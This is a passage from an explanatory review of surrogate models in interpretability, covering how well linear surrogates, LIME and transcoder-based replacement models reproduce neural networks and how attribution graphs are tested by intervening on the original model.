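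Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java code and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models matched the originals better on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for predictions that repeated a name from earlier in the code. For one head, which seems to be a copying head, agreement on these predictions was 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in the other languages. Deeper nesting in the Java code made no noticeable difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

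One remedy is to fit the simplification on more varied data. Friedman and colleagues expect this to help in some cases, but the simplification can still drop a feature that is important on rare inputs because it accounts for so little of the variation. Their models were small, and they changed only one head at a time. Simplifying many parts at once could produce larger errors.

### A good copy can be a poor guide to the world

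Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate agrees with the network, and the network may be wrong. Eshbaugh calls the R² between a network and its best linear surrogate the linearity score. In the insurance example from the previous section, the linearity score was 0.92, but the surrogate predicted actual costs less well (0.67) than either a linear formula fitted directly to them (0.78) or the network itself (0.87).

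Some gap between the two linear formulas is unavoidable on the data used for fitting, because the direct formula is by definition the best linear fit to the costs, but this gap is suspiciously large. If all the figures came from the same data and both formulas were ordinary least-squares fits, the difference of 0.11 would be the part of the network's error that is a linear function of the inputs. The network's total error is only 0.13, so a linear correction would raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Training would normally remove an error that is so easy to correct. The way the surrogate was fitted or tested probably explains part of the gap, so the gap's direction is more reliable than its size.

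Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80 per cent of the income range, and tested it on the lowest and highest 10 per cent as well. The table shows root-mean-square errors, so smaller is better.

| Income group | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
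| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate predicted prices best in the lowest group, where it was least faithful to the network. In the highest group it was more accurate than the network, although its fidelity was about the same as in the middle group. Fidelity therefore didn't indicate how well the surrogate predicted prices.

A surrogate used to check a network should reproduce the network's mistakes, since correcting them would hide them. Reproducing them becomes a problem when people use the surrogate to learn about house prices or disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate network would not show how the world works. An accurate network gives the right outputs, and a faithful explanation describes how the network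 gets them, but neither shows that the same process produces those outcomes in the world.

Freedman's two functions illustrate the argument. Suppose a natural process computes |x₁ − x₂|, and scientists have observed only the four rows of the table. A network that has learned ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) predicts every observation. A faithful explanation would show that the network uses the sum of the inputs, but scientists would be wrong to conclude that the natural process does too. Vidal and Ferry point out that it is common for many models of the same data to be almost equally accurate but rely on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect.

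Oh and Jin do think explanations can suggest hypotheses, if there is independent evidence to test them against. Oh describes a model that recognised type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. An explanation of the model highlighted fat cells near the clusters of hormone-producing cells. The researchers then measured the distances and found these clusters were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. The measurements support that finding whether or not the explanation was faithful to the model, but they don't yet show that the fat cells cause anything.

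### The same answers for different reasons

Two models can also agree because they use different inputs that are correlated. Suppose x₃ equals x₁ throughout the data. If one model computes |x₁ − x₂| and another computes |x₃ − x₂|, they agree on every example. But if someone changes x₁ and leaves x₃ alone, only the first model's output can change.

Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS of racial bias. ProPublica had fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and found that the linear model depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that doesn't. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not use race beyond these correlations, and that ProPublica's model could not settle the question. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Even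 if COMPAS doesn't use race as an input, it could still treat racial groups unequally.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how often agreement on answers comes with agreement on reasons. They wanted to know whether researchers can study an open language model, whose weights are public, to explain a closed one. The open model is a surrogate here in a looser sense, since nobody has fitted it to the closed one. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. Each answer gives a log-odds score,

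ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no).

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, the natural log of their ratio, ℓ, is 2.20. If removing one sentence from the passage changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, ℓ falls to 0.41, so the sentence's attribution, or effect on the answer, is 1.79.

Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' scores, and attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between their attributions. Both need only output probabilities, which some companies provide for closed models. Mechanistic fidelity compares what happens inside the models, so it requires open weights. Cross-level fidelity tests whether internal signals in the open model predict the other model's attributions. The table gives the median over pairs of models.

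| What the researchers compared | Removing sentences | Removing single words |
|---|---|---|
| Answers (prediction fidelity) | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Effects of removing text (attribution fidelity) | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Average attention to each part of the text (mechanistic) | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Size of the internal change after a removal (mechanistic) | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| Direction of that change, relative to "yes" and "no" (mechanistic) | 0.201 | 0.019 |
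| One model's attention and another's attributions (cross-level) | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The models often gave the same answer even when different words mattered to each. Open models also attended to much the same parts of the text, but where they attended was almost no guide to which parts affected another model's answer. An explanation of one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another just because their answers or attention are similar.

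The gap between the first two rows needs careful reading, because two models can get high prediction fidelity partly by answering "yes" and "no" to the same questions. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", median fidelity was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. Among those that both models also answered correctly, it was 0.214 for predictions and 0.559 for attributions. So prediction fidelity isn't always the higher of the two, and neither measure can replace the other.

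An open model can still be useful if people know when to rely on it. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence had most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of cases where a single part of the text most strongly supported the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for chance and 63 per cent for choosing by word overlap. In the remaining cases, it was right only 47 per cent of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help to identify the cases where it did well.

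These results come from multiple-choice tasks and models that are no longer the most capable. The researchers had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their providers don't release the necessary probabilities.

Even perfect agreement on attributions would not prove that two models work the same way. Freedman's two functions agree on all four rows of the table. Setting an input to 0 in any row gives a row that is also in the table, so the functions have identical attributions on these data, although one uses the difference between the inputs and the other uses their sum.

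### Why local explanations change

Local surrogates such as LIME have a further problem: their explanations can change when the network's answer hardly does. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure this by looking for a nearby input x′ that maximises

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where e(x) is the list of weights in the explanation for x and the bars stand for length. A high value means that a small change in the input can change the explanation a great deal.

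In the example network, the inputs (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) both give an output of 0.02. The exact local formulas at these inputs have weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are 2.83 apart, 100 times the distance of 0.028 between the inputs. Both explanations are still correct, because the network switches from one formula to the other between these inputs.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that explanations from LIME and SHAP were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring inputs for a small neural network. When they added slight noise to a handwritten digit, a network's confidence barely changed, but LIME's explanation changed markedly. They leave open whether an explanation should be more stable than the model it describes. Hiding a real change in the model's behaviour would be a mistake if the goal is to find faults in a network.

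The method itself can also change the explanation. LIME fits its formula to random samples, so two runs on the same input can give different weights. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that fixing the random number generator's starting point prevents this. But this only repeats the same sample, and a different one might still give a different explanation. Using more samples reduces this variation but doesn't remove the effect of the user's settings.

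Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out the effect of one setting for tables of data. This version of LIME divides each feature's range into bins, usually four, and records only whether a sample falls in the same bin as the input. The width again sets how quickly a sample's weight falls with distance. If the model is linear, their formula for a feature's average coefficient amounts to

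coefficient = slope × (average value inside the bin − average value outside it),

where both averages are weighted.

For example, suppose a feature has a slope of 10 and its values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The input's value is 0.6, which falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67.

| Width | Average inside the bin | Average outside | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
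| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.61 | −2.5 |
| 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 2.9 |

Raising this feature always raises the output, but LIME can assign it a positive effect, a negative effect or none, depending on the width. At a width of 0.5, most of the weight outside the bin belongs to samples just above it, so the average outside the bin is higher than the average inside.

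Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed the effect by running LIME on the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ with ten features, eight of them irrelevant. At a width of 1, the average coefficients were 11.4 for x₁ and −4.1 for x₂, although both features matter equally. At a width of 0.53, x₂ disappeared from the explanation. LIME correctly gave the irrelevant features coefficients close to 0, and with enough samples its results were stable at any one width. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) found that under different assumptions the number of bins has this effect and the width does not. For one linear model, using five bins instead of four brought every coefficient close to 0.

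In *s-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) measured how the width affects surrogates for a model that classifies wines. At a width of 0.1, all the surrogate's weights for one wine were 0. Increasing the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. In the two cases they examined closely, the surrogate explained at most 60 per cent of the variation in the model's outputs.

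A linear formula should be more accurate in a narrow neighbourhood, but LIME chooses its samples before it applies the width, so narrowing the neighbourhood doesn't bring the samples any closer to the input. With the weighting from the previous section and a width of 0.1, a sample at distance 1 has a weight of exp(−1/0.1²), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Almost all the weight then falls on the input itself, and a single point can't determine a slope. Gaudel and colleagues shrink the area they sample from along with the width. This keeps the explanation meaningful for smooth models, but it doesn't work for text.

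LIME's explanations also depend on what it puts in place of a removed part. *GLIME* (2023) compared explanations of the same inputs made using different replacements. Even with more than 2,000 samples, two explanations agreed on the most important feature less than 70 per cent of the time on average.

Smoothing can limit the instability of a surrogate's explanations. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, for a version of LIME with continuous samples, the explanation cannot change faster than a certain rate as the input changes. This limit is looser for networks with steep slopes and for narrow neighbourhoods. Widening the neighbourhood makes the explanation steadier, but it does so by averaging out the local behaviour the explanation is meant to describe. In the example network, drawing samples from a bell curve with a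 standard deviation of 0.5 around each input changes the weights at (0.51, 0.49) from (1, −1) to about (0.02, −0.02). The ratio falls from 100 to about 2.3, but both inputs now appear to matter little.

### What to ask for before relying on a surrogate

People can also design models whose surrogate explanations are misleading, so a user should not rely only on tests chosen by the model's owner.

Besides an overall fidelity score, the user should ask for separate scores for important groups and for the kinds of unfamiliar input the network is likely to receive. A list of the largest disagreements between the surrogate and the network is more useful than a more precise average. If the network makes high-stakes decisions, its owner should also train a readable model directly on the true labels. If that model is about as accurate as the network, it is probably the better choice.

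Testing a claim about why a network gives its answers requires an experiment on the network itself. If a surrogate relies heavily on income, changing only an applicant's income should change the network's output by about as much as the surrogate predicts. The changed cases should be realistic, because a network's response to an impossible applicant is weak evidence of how it treats real ones. When the surrogate is another language model, the comparison should cover how removing text affects each model's output, as well as whether their answers match.

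For a local explanation, the user should see several runs with different random samples. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures consistency by averaging Spearman's rank correlation over every pair of runs. If the three pairs from three runs have correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the consistency is 0.7. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that a modest number of runs is usually enough for LIME and SHAP, although five runs made the features of one dataset look easier to rank than they were. Runs with the same settings can share an error, so the user should also ask for results with other widths, bins and replacements. A feature whose weight changes sign between reasonable settings should not count as a reason for the decision.

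## Can a surrogate reproduce a network's internal steps?

A surrogate that imitates a network one layer at a time has to match the network's intermediate results as well as its final answer, so it has less room to reach the right answers by different steps. Most work on this approach concerns language models.

### Imitating one layer

The MLP layers of a language model, which consist of ordinary units, make its calculations hard to trace. According to Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, a feature that people can understand is typically a combination of a very large number of units, each with its own nonlinearity. A diagram of how one such feature affects another can therefore become unmanageably large.

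A transcoder is a surrogate for one MLP layer. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the general formulas:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the list of numbers that enters the layer, and ŷ is the transcoder's imitation of the layer's true output, y. The encoder, W_enc, turns x into z, a much longer list of feature activations, often 32 times as long. The function f is often ReLU. The decoder, W_dec, holds one fixed list of numbers for each feature, and each active feature adds its list, scaled by its activation, to ŷ.

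Training balances accuracy against sparsity. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, for example, minimise

(average of ‖y − ŷ‖²) / (variance of y) + λ × (average of z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first part is the share of the layer's variation that the transcoder fails to reproduce, or 1 − R². The second part penalises active features, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them active but increases the error. Mazur and colleagues also fix the length of every feature's decoder vector at 1. Otherwise, the transcoder could halve all its activations and double its decoder weights, which would reduce the penalty without changing the output.

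### Replacing every MLP layer

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a cross-layer version at Anthropic. Each feature still reads the input of one layer, but it can contribute to the output of that layer and of every later MLP layer. For layer ℓ,

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a¹ + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a² + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) aˡ.

JumpReLU outputs 0 until its input passes a learned threshold. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty of

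λ tanh(c × ‖W_dec,i‖ × aᵢ)

for each feature i, where ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of all its decoder lists taken together and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very strong activation costs little more than a strong one, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features.

Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of about 21.7 per cent.

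A replacement model uses the transcoder's output in place of every MLP layer's output and keeps the original attention layers. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original 50 per cent of the time. This test was deliberately hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

An error of 11.5 per cent can cause this many mismatches because errors accumulate. Each layer of the replacement model receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers before it, whereas the transcoder learned only from the original's inputs. Good scores for individual layers therefore don't guarantee that the whole model will match the original. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports R² values of typically 0.89 to 0.95 for image models, but these measure how well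 the transcoders reconstruct the MLP outputs, not how the network behaves once they replace its layers. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest comparing three tests: replacing one layer at a time, replacing all layers while feeding each the original's inputs, and replacing all layers and letting the errors spread. A copy that calculated every layer exactly would do about equally well on all three.

### Making the copy exact for one prompt

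To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP layer's true output and the transcoder's approximation of it, and add these differences, called error terms, to the replacement model as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the divisors the model uses to rescale its activations.

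On this prompt, the copy now has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original. The error terms guarantee this match, regardless of the transcoder's quality. Even a transcoder that always output 0 would match exactly, because the error terms would then equal the full MLP outputs.

Freezing makes the remaining links between features linear. The contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

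A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the weight of the link on this prompt. An activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contribute 1. All the contributions to a feature, including those from tokens and error terms, add up to its total before the threshold. The researchers can therefore work backwards from the output and calculate what produced each feature's activity. They draw the result as an attribution graph, in which tokens, features, error terms and possible outputs are points and the contributions are arrows.

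### How a model completes an acronym

In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the points and arrows with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of the points and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 per cent.

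They then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them and at the tokens they promote, and group features that have the same role on this prompt. For example, they group three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter, D, matters here.

The simplified graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The features for each word activate others that promote its first letter in the right position, such as "D first" or "A second". These activate features for "DA" and then for "DAG", which raise the score of the correct token. Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N has already been written.

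The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. In other cases, taking them as given leaves out the interesting part of the explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promoted this answer. The model presumably drew on that word because it also followed "Aunt", but the graph does not show this.

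### How much of a graph consists of error terms?

An error term has no label and no incoming arrows, so every path traced back to one ends without an explanation. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes two scores that measure the extent of this problem. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the prompt's tokens to the output through features alone. The completeness score is the share of each point's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error terms, averaged with more weight on points that have more influence on the output.

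Suppose that an output gets 80 per cent of its input from one feature and 20 per cent from error terms, and that the feature gets half its input from tokens and half from error terms. The replacement score is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, which gives

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.67.

Completeness gives credit for partial explanations, so it is usually the higher of the two scores. Ameisen and colleagues report the following scores for one prompt about interviews with a patent examiner.

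| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate one for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Even in the better graph, then, almost two fifths of the influence on the output passes through no complete explanation.

Mazur and colleagues applied the method to FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion model that generates an image in a few steps. Its early part processes the image and the text prompt in two parallel streams. They replaced 32 of its MLP layers, 16 in each stream, with transcoders and error terms. Each graph explains the activity of one feature at one step, not the whole image. For features in the text stream, other features accounted for 84 per cent of the total being explained. In the image stream, they accounted for only 46 per cent and error terms for 30 per cent, although the error terms' share includes parts of the graph that the researchers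 left untraced to save computing time. The graphs do not cover the model's 38 later blocks.

A surrogate that is accurate on average can still fail completely on some prompts. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model refusing a request for malicious software that was written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost everything in the graph above the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace what caused the refusal. Transcoders learn from typical text, so they probably do worst on prompts like this, which are also the ones safety researchers would most want to understand.

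### The same outputs from different steps

Error terms at least mark the places where the imitation is wrong. A transcoder can also reproduce a layer perfectly on its training data by means of features that the layer does not use. The example network, which computes |x₁ − x₂| with two hidden units, is a layer small enough to show this. Suppose that a transcoder imitates it with the features

g₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and g₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

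and the output g₁ − 2g₂. This is the second function that Freedman's networks learned.

| x₁ | x₂ | Network's units (h₁, h₂) | Transcoder's features (g₁, g₂) | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |

On these inputs, g₁ detects whether at least one input is 1 and g₂ detects whether both are, whereas the network's units detect which input is larger and by how much. Someone reading the transcoder would conclude that (1, 1) gives 0 because two active features cancel, but neither of the network's units is active on that input.

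The difference appears at (3, 0), where the network gives 3 and the transcoder gives 3 − 2 × 2 = −1. Adding an error term of 4 corrects the output but not the explanation of how the network computes it. If x₁ then rises from 3 to 4, the network's output rises to 4, while the corrected transcoder's falls to 4 − 2 × 3 + 4 = 2.

The sparsity penalty would help here, because the false features are active four times in the table and the true ones only twice. But it can also favour the wrong steps. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a very similar network, which outputs the absolute value of each number in a list using the units ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ). A transcoder trained on random lists recovered these units almost exactly. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, make up 5 per cent of the training data. The network needs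 three active units for this list, but the transcoder learned a single feature that detected the whole list and produced the whole answer. This is sparser, but it is not how the network computes the answer.

Such features appeared only when the data contained a repeated example and the training rewarded sparsity, both of which are common in practice. Language models also memorise some repeated passages, so such a feature can accurately describe the model. The transcoder alone is not enough to tell whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

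Olah calls the results preliminary but also gives a reason to expect the damage to be limited. Two sorting programs can produce the same sorted list by different methods, but if their memory also matches after every operation, they are probably the same program. Similarly, single-layer transcoders have to match the original network after every layer.

This argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because their features can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small logical model with known steps, where these transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same result. Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case in a real model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders showed a seven-step chain, all of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged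 into first-layer features. The merged graph is easier to read, but the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph omits it.

### Comparing how two layers respond to small changes

One way to detect false steps is to compare slopes as well as outputs. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much a slight rise in each input would change each output. Two layers that work the same way should have similar Jacobians.

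At (0.9, 0), for example, the example network and its imitation both output 0.9. If x₂ rises to 0.1, the network's output falls to 0.8 and the imitation's rises to 1. The slopes are (1, −1) for the network and (1, 1) for the imitation. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for tables with the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones, is

(1 × 1 + (−1) × 1) / (√2 × √2) = 0.

It is 0 wherever both functions have nonzero slopes, because one depends only on the difference between the inputs and the other only on their sum.

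The test also detects the memorised list in Olah's study. In the true network, each output depends only on its own input, so the Jacobian for the first three places has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. With the single memorising feature, all nine entries are equal, as if every output depended on all three inputs. The similarity between the two Jacobians is 3/(√3 × 3), or 0.58. When Olah added their squared difference to the training loss, the memorising feature disappeared, although some of the remaining features were slightly distorted.

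A transcoder can also do well on this test for the wrong reason, by adding barely active features with large weights, which affect the slopes much more than the output. A perfect match may not be the right goal anyway, because if a model stores features in superposition, its Jacobian also contains interference between them, which an explanation should leave out.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used the Jacobian to test transcoders for real language models. They first noticed that many transcoder features were near-copies of single units in the original layer, with similar input and output weights. In the later layers of Google's Gemma models, these near-copies made up 6 to 37 per cent of the transcoder's features, depending on the model's size, but 58 to 83 per cent of all feature activations. This adds to the evidence, described earlier, that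 single units are easier to interpret than many researchers had assumed.

For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the original's, using different sets of features.

| Features included | Similarity to the original layer's Jacobian |
|---|---|
| All | about 0.3 |
| Only near-copies of units | about 0.3 |
| Only the others | about 0.05 |

Interference may explain why the full transcoder reaches only 0.3. It is harder to explain why the features that are not copies of the network's own units contribute almost nothing. Transcoders were supposed to add these features, since the network's own units can be found without a transcoder.

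Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each from different random starting weights. Only about 22,000 features appeared in both, and almost half of those were copies of units. A feature that depends on the random starting weights is unlikely to be a step in the original network, even if it is easy to describe. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting points did nearly as well on several standard evaluations as fully trained ones.

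The other features have some use. For specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 76 per cent of the time, while the best unit almost never did. Transcoders also reconstruct a layer's output more accurately than a small selection of its most active units. But with a simple learned correction, such a selection reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, so part of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour.

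The Jacobian describes only the effects of very small changes, and the study mainly examined single-layer transcoders. In a preliminary look at two cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any unit. This fits the suspicion that the cross-layer links exist only in the surrogate, but it is not yet strong evidence.

### Testing the steps on the original network

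Defenders of these methods treat the graph as a set of predictions and test them by changing features in the original network. They do not claim that a replacement model is correct by itself. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by strength and reserve the strongest for features whose role researchers have tested by intervening in the network.

In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of one group of features at a time, inserted the changed output into the original model and measured the downstream effects. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" features, as expected from the graph.

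A second example is the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. On the first path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for this pair of digits, which then promotes answers ending in 5. The model needs the intermediate feature because no single feature can detect a sum directly. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's total is one number that depends on the first digit plus another that depends on the second. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

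When the researchers reversed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path weakened, the path for the approximate size stayed mostly intact, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. This confirms that there are two paths, but not that the last-digit path counts the remaining digit twice. Double counting would explain the 8, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, and 6 + 6 ends in 2.

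Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. This agreement is good but partly built in, because with the attention patterns frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to appear. Only effects that pass through further features are a real test. The researchers also usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. Reversing the single feature for "A second" had little effect until they multiplied its activation by −5.

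A stricter check is to make the same change to the local replacement model and the original, then compare the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Several layers later, they agreed much less, especially in size. A graph can therefore be right about which features matter and still be a poor guide to how a particular change would affect the model's output.

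Other checks have failed outright. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced three operations that language models use to maintain and use a store of facts about a user: extracting a fact from a conversation, deciding whether to add, change or delete an entry, and answering from the store. To test each graph, they removed its ten most frequent features and, for comparison, removed random active features from the same layers. The table shows the difference between the two effects on the probability of the model's original answer, in percentage points.

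| Operation | Qwen-3 with 0.6 billion parameters | Qwen-3 with 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting a fact | 0.4 | 69.7 |
| Deciding what to do with it | 25.9 | 41.7 |
| Answering from the store | 1.2 | 37.4 |

For the smaller model, the differences for extracting and answering were too small to distinguish from zero. The main features in two of the three graphs therefore had no detectable effect, even though the replacement model had chosen the same top token as the small model 98.7 per cent of the time. The small model may spread these operations over more than ten features or carry them out mainly through attention.

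The comparison with random features also matters when an intervention succeeds, since a large enough change to almost any part of a network will alter its output. Mazur and colleagues also compared their graphs with simpler ways of choosing features. FLUX tends to draw a stop sign red even if the prompt asks for a white one. In the graph for a feature that responds to red areas, this tendency came from text features for objects that are usually red. The researchers suppressed the red feature along with three others chosen either from the graph or by a simpler rule. A person then judged 240 pictures per method without knowing which method had produced each one.

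| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| The red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Red and the three most often active at the same time as it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The features selected using the graph do influence the colour. But their lead over features that are often active at the same time as the red one, which can be found without a graph, was not statistically significant. The graph's clearer advantage was that changing its features destroyed the object less often. The researchers also had to multiply the activations by −80, which took them far outside their normal range, so the experiment is better evidence that these features can change the colour than that they determine it in an ordinary picture.
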